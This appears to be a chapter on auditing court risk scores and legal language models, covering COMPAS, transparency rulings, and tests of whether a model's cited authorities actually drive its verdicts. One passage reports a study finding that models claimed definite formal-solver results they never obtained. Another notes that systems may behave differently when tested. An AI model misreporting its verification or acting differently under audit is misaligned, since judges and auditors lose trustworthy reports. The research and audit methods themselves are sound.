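The bouncer's stated reason, white shoes, is shown to be false when he lets in someone else wearing them. Le Merrer and Trédan look for pairs like this, in which two inputs match on every disclosed factor but get different results. One pair proves that an undisclosed factor matters, provided the system always gives the same answer to the same input. With a language model, the difference has to exceed the variation between reruns. The court-appointed expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case wanted CK to receive other people's scores, which would have let CK look for such pairs.

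It can take many queries to find a decision that depends on a hidden factor. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and chose four factors that a lender might hide: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced real applicants' values for these factors with those of other real applicants. Changing sex and marital status altered 0.27% of the decisions, and changing all four factors together altered 4.25%. They calculated that a tester who wanted 99% confidence that no hidden factor affected the decisions would need 160 pairs of original and altered applicants when changing all four factors, and 2,555 when changing only sex and marital status. The system's owner may also limit or block that many queries.

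These figures apply to a tester who swaps values blindly and sees only "good risk" or "bad risk". Dorn's lawyer had a specific suspicion and a ten-point score, which can show smaller effects. A single rerun showed her that the postcode affected Dorn's score. If the score had stayed at 8, she would have learned much less.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always at least be able to query the system, because querying gives concrete evidence about that particular system and works for any kind of model. The paper is too confident in adding that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, since the owner may connect the auditor to a different version, or the system may behave differently when tested. A court can reduce the first risk by letting the auditor use the same terminal as the clerks.

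### What code, weights and documents add

Access to the program helps most when a person can read its code. If Dorn's risk tool is a short formula that never takes the address as an input, an expert can establish this by reading the formula, whereas thousands of queries would only show that it is likely. An expert can also learn from the code which ground for refusal a program checks first.

An auditor who has a neural network's weights can preserve the exact model, run it as often as she likes without the supplier watching, and examine its intermediate calculations, even though the weights are not labelled with criteria such as "postcode". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that access to the weights lets auditors attack the model more effectively and train it further, which can reveal behaviour that ordinary questions miss.

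The same paper argues for "outside-the-box" access, which covers the supplier's methods, data, documentation and internal tests. This evidence may take the least work to examine. If the supplier of Dorn's tool once made a chart of average scores by district, his lawyer would learn more from that chart than from a month spent studying the model's weights. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose what access they had. That would be a sensible condition for any certificate a court relies on, because "independently audited" could mean that somebody spent a week examining the code or an afternoon reading the supplier's leaflet.

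### Grounds for refusing access

*Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* (Metikos, 2024) identifies technical opacity, concerns about integrity, and the rights and interests of outsiders as obstacles to explaining the systems that profile litigants. A system's owner will usually describe the last two as trade secrecy, security or the risk of gaming. Le Merrer and Trédan list other motives for secrecy, such as avoiding prosecution or bad press. Because a claim of secrecy can hide any of these motives, someone other than the owner has to see the material before accepting the claim. EU data protection law provides for this when a controller claims a trade secret, and Brazil's law at least permits an audit for discrimination.

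Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason for refusing to publish the whole formula than for refusing a few runs. Dorn's lawyer needed only one run with an altered address, and the result would be no use to a competitor. Someone could reconstruct a simple formula from enough runs, so a supplier can reasonably ask for a limit on their number or a promise of confidentiality. It is harder to see why the supplier's commercial interest should outweigh a defendant's liberty when a court could protect both by having an expert inspect the formula in private.

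Publishing source code may help attackers find weaknesses, and training data may contain other people's court files. These are good reasons to control how the auditor works, but not to refuse inspection altogether. She can inspect the code on an isolated machine and test the system with invented defendants.

One argument against disclosing the criteria is that people will adapt to them. How much this matters depends on the factor. If defendants learn that missed hearings raise the score and start turning up, the court gets what it wants. Defendants cannot change their age. They could give a relative's address in another area, but a factor so easy to fake is a doubtful basis for detention. The danger is more serious with a language model, because a party who knew the exact prompt might write submissions aimed at the software instead of the judge. A court could reasonably withhold the prompt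 from the parties while the case is pending, but that risk is no reason to withhold it from an auditor.

### Five rulings on criteria that people could not check

Courts in several countries have ruled on cases where an authority relied on software that the people affected couldn't examine. The five rulings below all concern public administration, and none dealt with a judge's own use of AI.

The Raad van State (2017), the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, considered a dispute about livestock farms near protected nature areas. A program called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen a farm would deposit in those areas. A farm needed a permit if it would deposit more than 1 mole per hectare a year. Between 0.05 and 1 mole, it normally only had to notify the authorities, and below 0.05 it had to do neither. AERIUS was already unusually open. Anyone could run it on a public website,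 where 190 fact sheets described its methods and data.

The judges nevertheless saw a risk that partly automated decisions would be a "black box" to people challenging a permit and leave them at a disadvantage against the authorities. They held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on their own initiative. This duty went further than most rights to an explanation, because objectors did not have to ask first. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that commentators had overlooked this part of the ruling.

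In August 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court extended the idea to property valuations for tax. If a decision results wholly or partly from an automated process, and the owner wants to check it, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions transparent and verifiable. The words "or partly" avoid the difficulty with "solely" in the GDPR. A 2023 opinion from the Parket bij de Hoge Raad, which advises the Supreme Court, considered what to do when one input in a valuation, the residual value of a building, can't be verified. The advocate general suggested that policymakers look for a way to derive this figure verifiably from market data. If they couldn't find one, he thought it might be time to set the figure at zero. The opinion was not binding, but it offers a practical way to handle a factor that nobody can substantiate.

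In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a challenge to teacher ratings based partly on a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, so the teachers couldn't recalculate their scores, and the district did not verify them either. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

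The judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. In his view, if a public body makes important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The case settled later that year, before a trial. The district agreed not to fire teachers based on these scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

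In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council relied on a law's safeguards to uphold its provisions allowing the administration to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must say that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without harming protected interests, such as public security, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain in detail how the system treated the person. The Council concluded that an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

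In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a state program that electricity suppliers use to check whether customers qualify for a discount for vulnerable households. Civio, a transparency organisation, believed the program was refusing people who qualified. It had already obtained the right to technical descriptions and test results, but only the code would let it compare the program with the legal conditions for the discount. The government withheld the code, and the lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court instead treated access to the code as part of the public's right to scrutinise automated administration. It gave intellectual property less weight because the program belonged to the state, and considered that outside scrutiny can improve a program's security.

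### How far the reasoning reaches courts' own tools

The Dutch rulings rest on the inequality between a citizen and an authority that controls the software. If a prosecutor or probation service gives the judge a risk score, Dorn is in much the same position as someone objecting to a farm permit, so the reasoning applies easily. It applies less well if only the judge uses a drafting assistant, because the prosecutor then knows as little about the assistant as Dorn does. It is also unclear whether the right to adversarial proceedings covers a court's own drafts.

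The French decision concerns decisions based on an algorithm alone, which a judge's ruling is not. French law has separate rules for courts, which are stricter in one respect. A court decision that assesses someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The due process argument from Houston should be stronger when a person could lose his liberty rather than his job. But American courts have not consistently accepted this. Wisconsin, for example, has allowed a secret formula to be used in sentencing, and the Houston ruling does not bind other courts.

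In Spain, the transparency law applied in the BOSCO ruling covers the judges' governing body only in its administrative activities. But it also covers ministries and regional governments, which supply much of the courts' software. The law would therefore give someone a reasonable basis for asking a ministry for a court tool's code, but not for asking a judge for her prompts.

Courts, unlike a tax office, can also refuse to release records on the ground that judges' deliberations are secret. This can justify withholding the drafts and edits in Dorn's case, or showing them only to an appeal court or an independent examiner. It can hardly justify withholding the risk tool's formula, version history or test results, which existed before his arrest and reveal nothing about his judge's thinking.

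AERIUS and BOSCO apply calculations and rules that people wrote, so disclosing the program largely discloses the criteria. The same would be true of INACIA's fixed rules on urgency. An order to publish a language model's source code would give a litigant very little information about the criteria, because the code mostly describes how to multiply the weights. The nearest equivalent would be to give her the saved records of her own case and let an expert query the same version of the model.

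Houston's remedy is easier to apply elsewhere because it works even when nobody can inspect the system. A judge who learns that neither she nor the parties can verify a score can decide the case without it, although she may already have seen it. She needs no new statute, expert or cooperation from the supplier.

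## Checking a risk score or an outcome predictor

Dorn's lawyer now has the clerk's entries, the right version of the risk tool and permission to run it. She should first check that the entries are correct. She can then recalculate the score if she has the formula, or rerun the tool with one fact changed at a time if she doesn't. Either way, she should look for factors that nobody declared.

Most people who have tried to check a real risk score had much less access. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool used across the US criminal justice system. Its developer, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, treated the formula as a trade secret, so courts and researchers had to argue about it without seeing it.

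### Checking the entries

The lawyer compares each value in the tool with the document it came from. This takes patience but no knowledge of computing, and it can be worthwhile because long forms tend to contain mistakes. The COMPAS questionnaire, for example, has 137 items. An error rate of 1% would put an average of 1.4 wrong entries on each form, and about a quarter of forms would have none if the errors are independent. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, overstate the problem when they warn that this rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form.

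Most of the items also don't affect the risk scores. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answers a different article, classes the vast majority as "needs factors", which help officials plan treatment and support. The score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the items. Even so, if 1% of entries were wrong, about 23% of those scores would include at least one wrong entry.

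Finding a wrong entry may not be enough to get a decision changed. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), an earlier version of the same study, describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed the error on his form only afterwards, and he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. To show that, he needed the formula or a second run with the entry corrected.

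A simple formula doesn't prevent data entry errors either. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a much simpler tool, which made his record look far shorter than it was. He went free before his trial and murdered a bystander.

### Recalculating the score and rerunning the tool

Suppose the supplier of Dorn's tool publishes a formula that gives one point for each missed hearing, one for each pending charge, and two for being under 25. Dorn is 23 and has two missed hearings and one pending charge, so his score should be 5, but the tool returned 8. If the entries are right, the extra three points must come from a different version of the formula or from a factor the supplier left out.

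A matching total would not have ruled out an undeclared factor. Postcode, for example, might add nothing in Dorn's district but three points in another, so the lawyer would need to recalculate the scores of defendants from several districts.

Without a formula, she changes one entry at a time and runs the tool again.

| Change to Dorn's file | New score |
|---|---|
| One missed hearing instead of two | 7 |
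| No pending charge | 7 |
| Aged 26 instead of 23 | 6 |
| Address across the river | 5 |

The address, which the supplier's leaflet omits, has the largest effect. Changing one input at a time works well here because the tool only adds points. The lawyer should also ask for the full record of what the tool received, since software may draw on a police or court database that the clerk's screen doesn't show.

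The hardest factors to find are proxies, which indicate something else because the two tend to go together. If the tool has no field for ethnicity, the supplier can truthfully say that the tool doesn't use ethnicity, and the lawyer has no ethnicity entry to change. But if most people on Dorn's side of the river belong to one minority, the three extra points mostly go to members of that minority. COMPAS doesn't need a field for poverty either, because its questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, which can indicate poverty.

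To detect a proxy, an auditor needs the scores of many people. She compares defendants who are alike on the declared factors and checks whether one group still scores higher. The result depends on how she adjusts for those factors, which is why researchers have disagreed about COMPAS.

### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high COMPAS scores for pretrial risk, reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The judge imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

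Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because the secrecy of COMPAS prevented him from checking its accuracy. Wisconsin's Supreme Court turned him down in July 2016. According to Justice Bradley's (2016) majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, he had the scores and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, for example that police had arrested him 12 times before. He could dispute any of those answers, but he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed them or turned them into a score.

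The majority thought this was enough. In the earlier cases that Loomis relied on, the defendants hadn't seen the information, whereas Loomis had the same copy as the sentencing judge. The majority also made up for some of the missing information with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the scores as based largely on criminal history. Loomis had no means of testing this general explanation from the supplier.

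The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The majority accepted the use of gender on the grounds that it improved accuracy, without establishing which account was right. Anyone with the software could have found out by changing only the recorded gender. COMPAS first calculates a raw score and then converts it to a scale of 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference group. If the raw score changed, gender was in the formula, and if only the final score changed, the state was right.

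The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

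- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
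- Northpointe developed it for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate and useful, but they mostly describe what a judge doesn't know. She can't use them to work out whether a particular high score is too high, or by how much. The majority allowed for the list of warnings to change as new research appeared.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe, the supplier of COMPAS, had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason. The brief would have been only the company's own account, but the justices could at least have asked Northpointe for the information the lawyers lacked.

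### Reconstructing COMPAS from Florida data

Rudin and colleagues later tested the supplier's guide. They couldn't run COMPAS, so they used the records of people it had scored in Broward County, Florida. Most of the data came from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, part of a 2016 news investigation, and they added probation records from the county clerk.

The guide gives an equation for the raw score for violent reoffending. Written out with separate weights, it is:

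score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret, but we can still test whether each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount at 20 as at 50, as the form of the equation implies.

To isolate the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked for people who were first arrested at their current age and had no other known risk points. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so they form the lower edge of a chart of scores against age. Under the guide's equation that edge should be a straight line, but it flattened with age. The score fell by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, 0.070 up to about 35, 0.040 up to about 48, and 0.026 after that. A year of age therefore seemed to lower the score nearly eight times as much for a teenager as for someone of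 50.

The method depends on finding somebody at most ages who has the lowest possible value on everything else. The researchers could largely check this for criminal records, but they had no data for the 12 items on education and work. If nearly every teenager scores some points on those items, the lower edge will be too high at young ages and will bend even if the formula is a straight line, so the bend is good evidence against the guide's equation but not proof.

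They then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. Even flexible machine-learning methods predicted it poorly, so the researchers concluded that both the general and the violent score seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. This casts doubt on the guide's description of the scores as based largely on that history, which the Loomis ruling had relied on. However, the researchers listed several other possible explanations, including flawed data, missing questionnaire items and a different way of counting offences.

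The disagreement between Rudin and colleagues and ProPublica shows how much a proxy analysis depends on its assumptions. ProPublica found that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants even after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's result, but objected that three age groups were too crude for a score that changes so quickly with age among young defendants. If Black defendants in the data are younger on average, any effect of age that the adjustment misses can look like an effect of race.

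After the researchers subtracted their estimate of age's effect from the COMPAS general score, adding race barely improved their predictions of what remained. With one method, the typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond what age and criminal history already capture. This finding is narrow because arrest records can themselves reflect where police patrol, so a score can burden one group through criminal history alone.

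The study also lists people with long records and very low scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. Rudin and colleagues think such scores should be impossible unless somebody entered the record wrongly or left it out. But their other result suggests that criminal history has little weight in the formula. If so, a long record could produce a low score without any mistake.

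An odd score may also follow from the rules. COMPAS leaves the current charge out of these two scores, so a man charged with kidnapping who has no earlier record could correctly receive a 1. An auditor who finds a strange result should check the person's entries before calling it an error, but Rudin and colleagues didn't have those entries.

### The developer's reply and the limits of reconstruction

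*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers a reply by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza for Northpointe. They objected that the study had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a full technical one, and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. This comes close to conceding the point about age, because if the formula transforms age before applying a weight, the printed equation is not what COMPAS calculates. Rudin and colleagues reasonably ask how a practitioner was supposed to know that an equation was informal.

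The developer's objection about criminal history was stronger, because COMPAS counts arrests and the study had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship and accepted that they might find more with cleaner data. The finding about criminal history is therefore considerably weaker than the one about age.

Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using the tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues answer that "agency" doesn't include the person being scored. If the developer is right, a defence lawyer should ask the corrections department for this information as well as the supplier. The hearing in Loomis would also look worse, because the state was a party and its lawyer still couldn't explain the tool to the justices. By the time of this exchange, the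 company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect the product without keeping the method secret.

Outside reconstruction is most useful for testing a definite public statement, such as the guide's equation. It can't establish the true formula, because several formulas may fit the same records, and only the developer can say which one the software uses. Results from one Florida county may not hold for another version of the software or another population. Loomis also couldn't have learned from the study whether his own scores were right.

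A tester with access to the software could answer the question about age in a few minutes by entering the same invented person at 20, 30, 40 and 50, keeping the age at first arrest fixed, and checking whether the raw score fell by equal steps. The ease of this test is a strong argument for letting independent auditors run such tools before courts adopt them. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), submitted to the US Justice Department's research agency, recommends transparency and independent audits for all systems, from a spreadsheet that calculates a risk score to a large language model. Including spreadsheets is sensible because a score from a short secret formula can lead a court to keep someone in custody as easily as a score from a neural network can.

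### Predictors that read documents

Some court software assigns text to a class, such as "uphold" or "reject". If the user enters separate claims, as with ADELE, a tester can remove one claim at a time and run the software again. When the input is a whole judgment or case file, there are no separate fields to change, so testers usually remove or replace words.

Anyone checking a model's explanation should first find out which words the model received. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal English that accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 80% of the training documents were longer, so the model received only the first 256 and last 256 tokens of each of those. If a supplier's explanation cited a fact that appeared only in the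 omitted middle of such a document, the explanation would be false, and a checker could show this without running the model.

The study tested whether trying to reduce bias changes how faithful a model's explanations are. It used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model had to identify which of ten articles of the Convention each applicant claimed the state had breached. These claims are easier to label than outcomes, and a model that identifies them well may not predict rulings well.

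El Kacemi and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one ordinary and one with an added penalty. The penalty drew on a psychological theory that people stereotype groups by warmth and competence. It pushed the model to represent opposites on those two dimensions far apart, which they hoped would weaken stereotyped associations. Because a single run can mislead, they trained each version five times from different random starting points. The penalty appeared to make the model more accurate in the first run, but this advantage disappeared over all five runs.

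To measure disparity, they compared how often the model assigned an article to documents with and without words about gender or ethnicity. To measure faithfulness, they ranked words with SHAP, which estimates each word's Shapley value, and tested the top-ranked words for sufficiency and comprehensiveness on 200 documents. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Model with penalty |
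|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (macro F1, high is good) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gender disparity (low is good) | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Ethnicity disparity (low is good) | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency, top 1% of tokens (low is faithful) | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% of tokens (low is faithful) | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty didn't reduce disparity. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a drop of at least 0.05 as meaningful, and neither change came near it. Sufficiency got worse in all five runs, while comprehensiveness hardly moved. Sufficiency worsened by about as much when they paired the same words at random, which removed any link to stereotypes, so the damage came from this kind of training penalty in general.

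The experiment shows that explanations can change while disparity stays the same. If a supplier says its retrained model now gives different reasons, a court shouldn't take this as evidence of fairer treatment. A faithfulness test of the old version also isn't evidence about the new one, even if the new one is just as accurate. The experiment didn't remove any bias, so it can't show how removing bias affects explanations.

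The disparity figures may be unreliable because they group documents by words in the text instead of facts about the person. A judgment can mention refugees, for example, without the applicant being one. The word list for gender also matched 931 of the 1,000 test documents, which left only 69 for comparison. The split for ethnicity was less uneven, at 136 to 864.

The faithfulness figures have a problem too. For the ordinary model, keeping ten times as many of the top-ranked words barely changed sufficiency, from 0.129 to 0.128. If those words had driven the prediction, keeping more of them should have improved sufficiency. The measure may partly reflect how the model reacts to an almost entirely blank page, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. Sufficiency also got worse under a second explanation method, but that test used the same kind of blanked pages.

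An auditor can make realistic changes to a case instead of using blank pages. For example, she could replace "a Roma applicant" with "an applicant" throughout a complete case, leave the legal facts alone, and see whether the prediction changes. She would have to exclude cases in which the applicant alleges discrimination, because ethnicity is then one of the legal facts.

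## Checking the legal grounds that a language model gives

The court's drafting assistant proposed detaining Dorn and cited article 12 of the bail statute. His lawyer can check whether the article exists, whether it permits detention on these facts, and whether the assistant's proposal depended on it. A statute book is enough for the first two checks, but for the third she has to run the assistant again.

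A draft can fail any one of these checks and pass the others. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) points out that a model may invent a citation even though its verdict follows the real law, or cite a real and accurate authority that had no effect on its verdict.

### Whether the authority exists and supports the result

Every citation is worth looking up, because language models sometimes invent references. Each lookup takes a minute, and software can do it automatically against a legal database. The lawyer should also check that she is reading the version of article 12 that was in force on the day of the hearing, since a model may reproduce an older text.

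Support is harder to check because legal texts leave a lot unsaid. Suppose article 12 permits a court to detain a defendant who "has failed to attend" two hearings. Dorn missed two, but he was in hospital for one of them. The article supports detention only if missing a hearing while in hospital counts as failing to attend, and the draft doesn't address this.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, looked for such gaps in real non-disclosure agreements. They relabelled pairs of contract clauses and statements about what the contract requires, counting a statement as entailed only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. Compared with the original annotators' labels, 71 statements changed from entailed to neutral, and only 14 changed from neutral to entailed. One clause, for example, limited the use of information to the purpose for which a party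 had disclosed it. It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state that purpose.

A court should not demand strict entailment for every citation, since much sound legal reasoning relies on background assumptions. Even the two trained annotators in this study agreed on only 81.0% of the labels. A court could more realistically expect a draft to state its assumptions, which would let Dorn's lawyer argue about the hospital.

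Wang and colleagues also found that models reported formal support they did not have. Five language models translated the clauses into formal logic and reported the result of running a solver, a program that checks whether logical statements are consistent. The researchers then ran the solver themselves. The models had often reported a definite result where the solver returned "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding inputs that the solver could not process, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

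The models' reported answers were more accurate than the solver's, partly because the translations into logic contained many errors. But a judge who read "formally verified" would believe that a logical proof supported the answer, when the model had reasoned informally. If a supplier claims formal verification, the court should ask for the solver's own output.

### Swapping the authority

The assistant may have chosen detention based on the facts and added article 12 because bail decisions usually cite it. Sadhu and colleagues tested for this with an authority swap, in which they replaced the named legal authority, kept the facts the same and compared the verdicts.

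Researchers gave a model the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. They told the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict in a fixed form. They then asked the same model about the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 and probably none of Article 3. If it finds a violation of both, the choice of article may have made no difference to its verdict.

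They adapted the method to three other tasks:

- For US Supreme Court opinions, the model had to say whether an opinion belonged to one subject area, such as criminal procedure, and then whether it belonged to another. A subject area is only loosely a legal authority.
- For non-disclosure agreements, it had to say whether the contract contained one obligation, and then whether it contained another.
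- In CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model reads an excerpt from a US decision that cites a precedent, and picks the precedent's holding (the rule it stands for) from five options. Here the researchers changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe".

The tests covered seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, though not every model did every task. Each model normally received 30 cases per swap.

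| Task | Swap | Verdicts that changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 6 (fair trial) to Article 14 (discrimination) | 46.4–65.5% |
| US Supreme Court | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| US Supreme Court | First Amendment to civil rights | 33.3–56.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | One obligation to another | 43.3–50.0% |
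| CaseHOLD | Precedent's name to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. High scores were easy to get because the instructions required the models to name an authority and most of the questions contained the right one. A model could score 100% by repeating the question in its opening sentence, and these models did roughly that. A court that tells its drafting assistant to cite the governing article should expect a citation in every draft, even when the article made no difference.

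### What an unchanged verdict can mean

A score of 100% would be the wrong target, even though the percentages in the table look low. If the state did nothing unlawful, "no violation" is correct whichever article the tester names, so a model that outputs it twice has made no mistake.

In the contract task, the correct answers for the two obligations differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its answer 40% of the time. The six models tested changed theirs slightly too often. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed its answer in 13 agreements. The correct answer changed in eight of these but stayed the same in the other five, so the model must have given one wrong answer in each of those five.

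On the Supreme Court task, half of the sampled opinions belonged to the subject area in the original question, and each opinion has only one area. A perfect model would therefore have changed its answer at least half the time. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed 76.7% of its answers on criminal procedure and economic activity. This may be close to the right figure, since the model also classified 96.7% of the opinions correctly.

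Cases where the correct answers differ are the most informative, because a model that applies the law correctly must change its verdict in every one. When Sadhu and colleagues restricted the test to these cases, the models changed their verdicts in 21.4% to 53.3% of the European cases, 33.3% to 66.7% of the American cases and 50.0% to 66.7% of the contracts. This is their best evidence that the models' verdicts often don't follow the authority in the question.

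This still does not prove that the explanations were unfaithful, because a model can consider both articles and get one of them wrong. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict least often in these European cases, but in the main sample it had answered only 48.1% of the Article 8 questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. It may simply be bad at human rights law. Either way, a judge cannot treat the citation as a sign that the model applied the article properly.

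The CaseHOLD results need a different reading because the excerpt may contain everything needed to pick the right holding, with the precedent's name serving only as a label. If so, a good lawyer would give the same answer after the name changed. The low figures therefore show that the name was often unnecessary, but they do not establish whether the models used the precedent's content. A verdict can also stay the same because another ground is sufficient by itself.

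Dorn's lawyer can avoid most of these ambiguities by choosing a replacement that could not justify detention. Suppose article 40 of the same statute covers the return of seized property. If the clerk enters article 40 and the assistant still proposes detention, citing article 40 in fluent legal prose, its citations clearly don't show what it relies on. If the assistant replies that article 40 is irrelevant and proposes detention under article 12 anyway, it has detected the swap, and the lawyer has learned much less. She could then change the text of article 12 that the assistant receives so that it forbids detention for missed hearings, and see whether the proposal changes.

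### Controls for a changed verdict

A changed verdict also needs checking, because a language model may respond to any change in its prompt. Sadhu and colleagues used two controls on the European cases. In one, they reworded the question but kept the article, so the verdict should have stayed the same. In the other, they replaced the article with a placeholder, an invented legal authority. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed in each condition, starting from Article 8.

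| Model | Swap to Article 3 | Same question reworded | Placeholder | Swap where correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 13.8 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 13.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 23.3 | 46.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

For every model, rewording changed fewer verdicts than the real swap did, which suggests that the swap measures more than sensitivity to phrasing. But rewording still changed about one in seven to one in four verdicts, so a single changed verdict proves little, as with reruns of the same file.

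For both Qwen models, the placeholder, an authority that does not exist, changed more verdicts than Article 3 did. Sadhu and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the measured effect may be a general reaction to a changed prompt, and they call the problem unresolved. The placeholder is also an imperfect control, because a model could reasonably answer that nobody can violate a non-existent article. That answer would change its verdict in every case where it had found a violation of Article 8. Many changed verdicts under the placeholder could therefore reflect either instability or close attention to the authority.

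Rewording is the cleaner control for a court, since everyone can agree in advance that the verdict should not change.

### Reading the verdict as it forms

The authority swap uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Sadhu and colleagues had the models' weights, so they could also track the verdict as each model wrote its chain of thought. They wanted to know whether the model reached a verdict before it introduced the law.

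A language model calculates the probabilities for its next word from a long list of numbers called its hidden state. At the end of each sentence, the researchers did this calculation for the verdict words alone. If "YES" was at least one and a half times as probable as "NO", they recorded a leaning towards yes. If the two were closer, they recorded no clear leaning. They did the same with the five numbered options in CaseHOLD. The European verdicts consist of several word fragments, so for those they took the 200 most probable next fragments and counted how many suggested a violation and how many suggested none, correcting for words that are common anyway.

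The commitment step is the first sentence from which the leaning stays the same to the end. Suppose the assistant writes seven sentences about Dorn, and the readings are, in order, unclear, release, detain, unclear, detain, detain, detain. The commitment step is sentence five. Sentence three does not count, although its reading is also detain, because the reading for sentence four is unclear.

In the reported results, no model reached the commitment step before naming the authority. However, the method could hardly have detected an earlier commitment, because the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence and the readings began only at the end of a sentence. The researchers therefore also checked whether the model named the authority again at or after the commitment step. On the Article 8 cases, between 20.0% and 70.0% of answers did so, depending on the model.

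Whether a model mentioned the article again later in its answer was a poor guide to how much its verdict depended on the article. Qwen3-14B did so most often, yet its verdicts changed least when the article changed. Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts changed most, though it mentioned the article again in only a third of its answers. A judge who sees article 12 in both the first and last paragraphs of a draft therefore learns very little about its influence.

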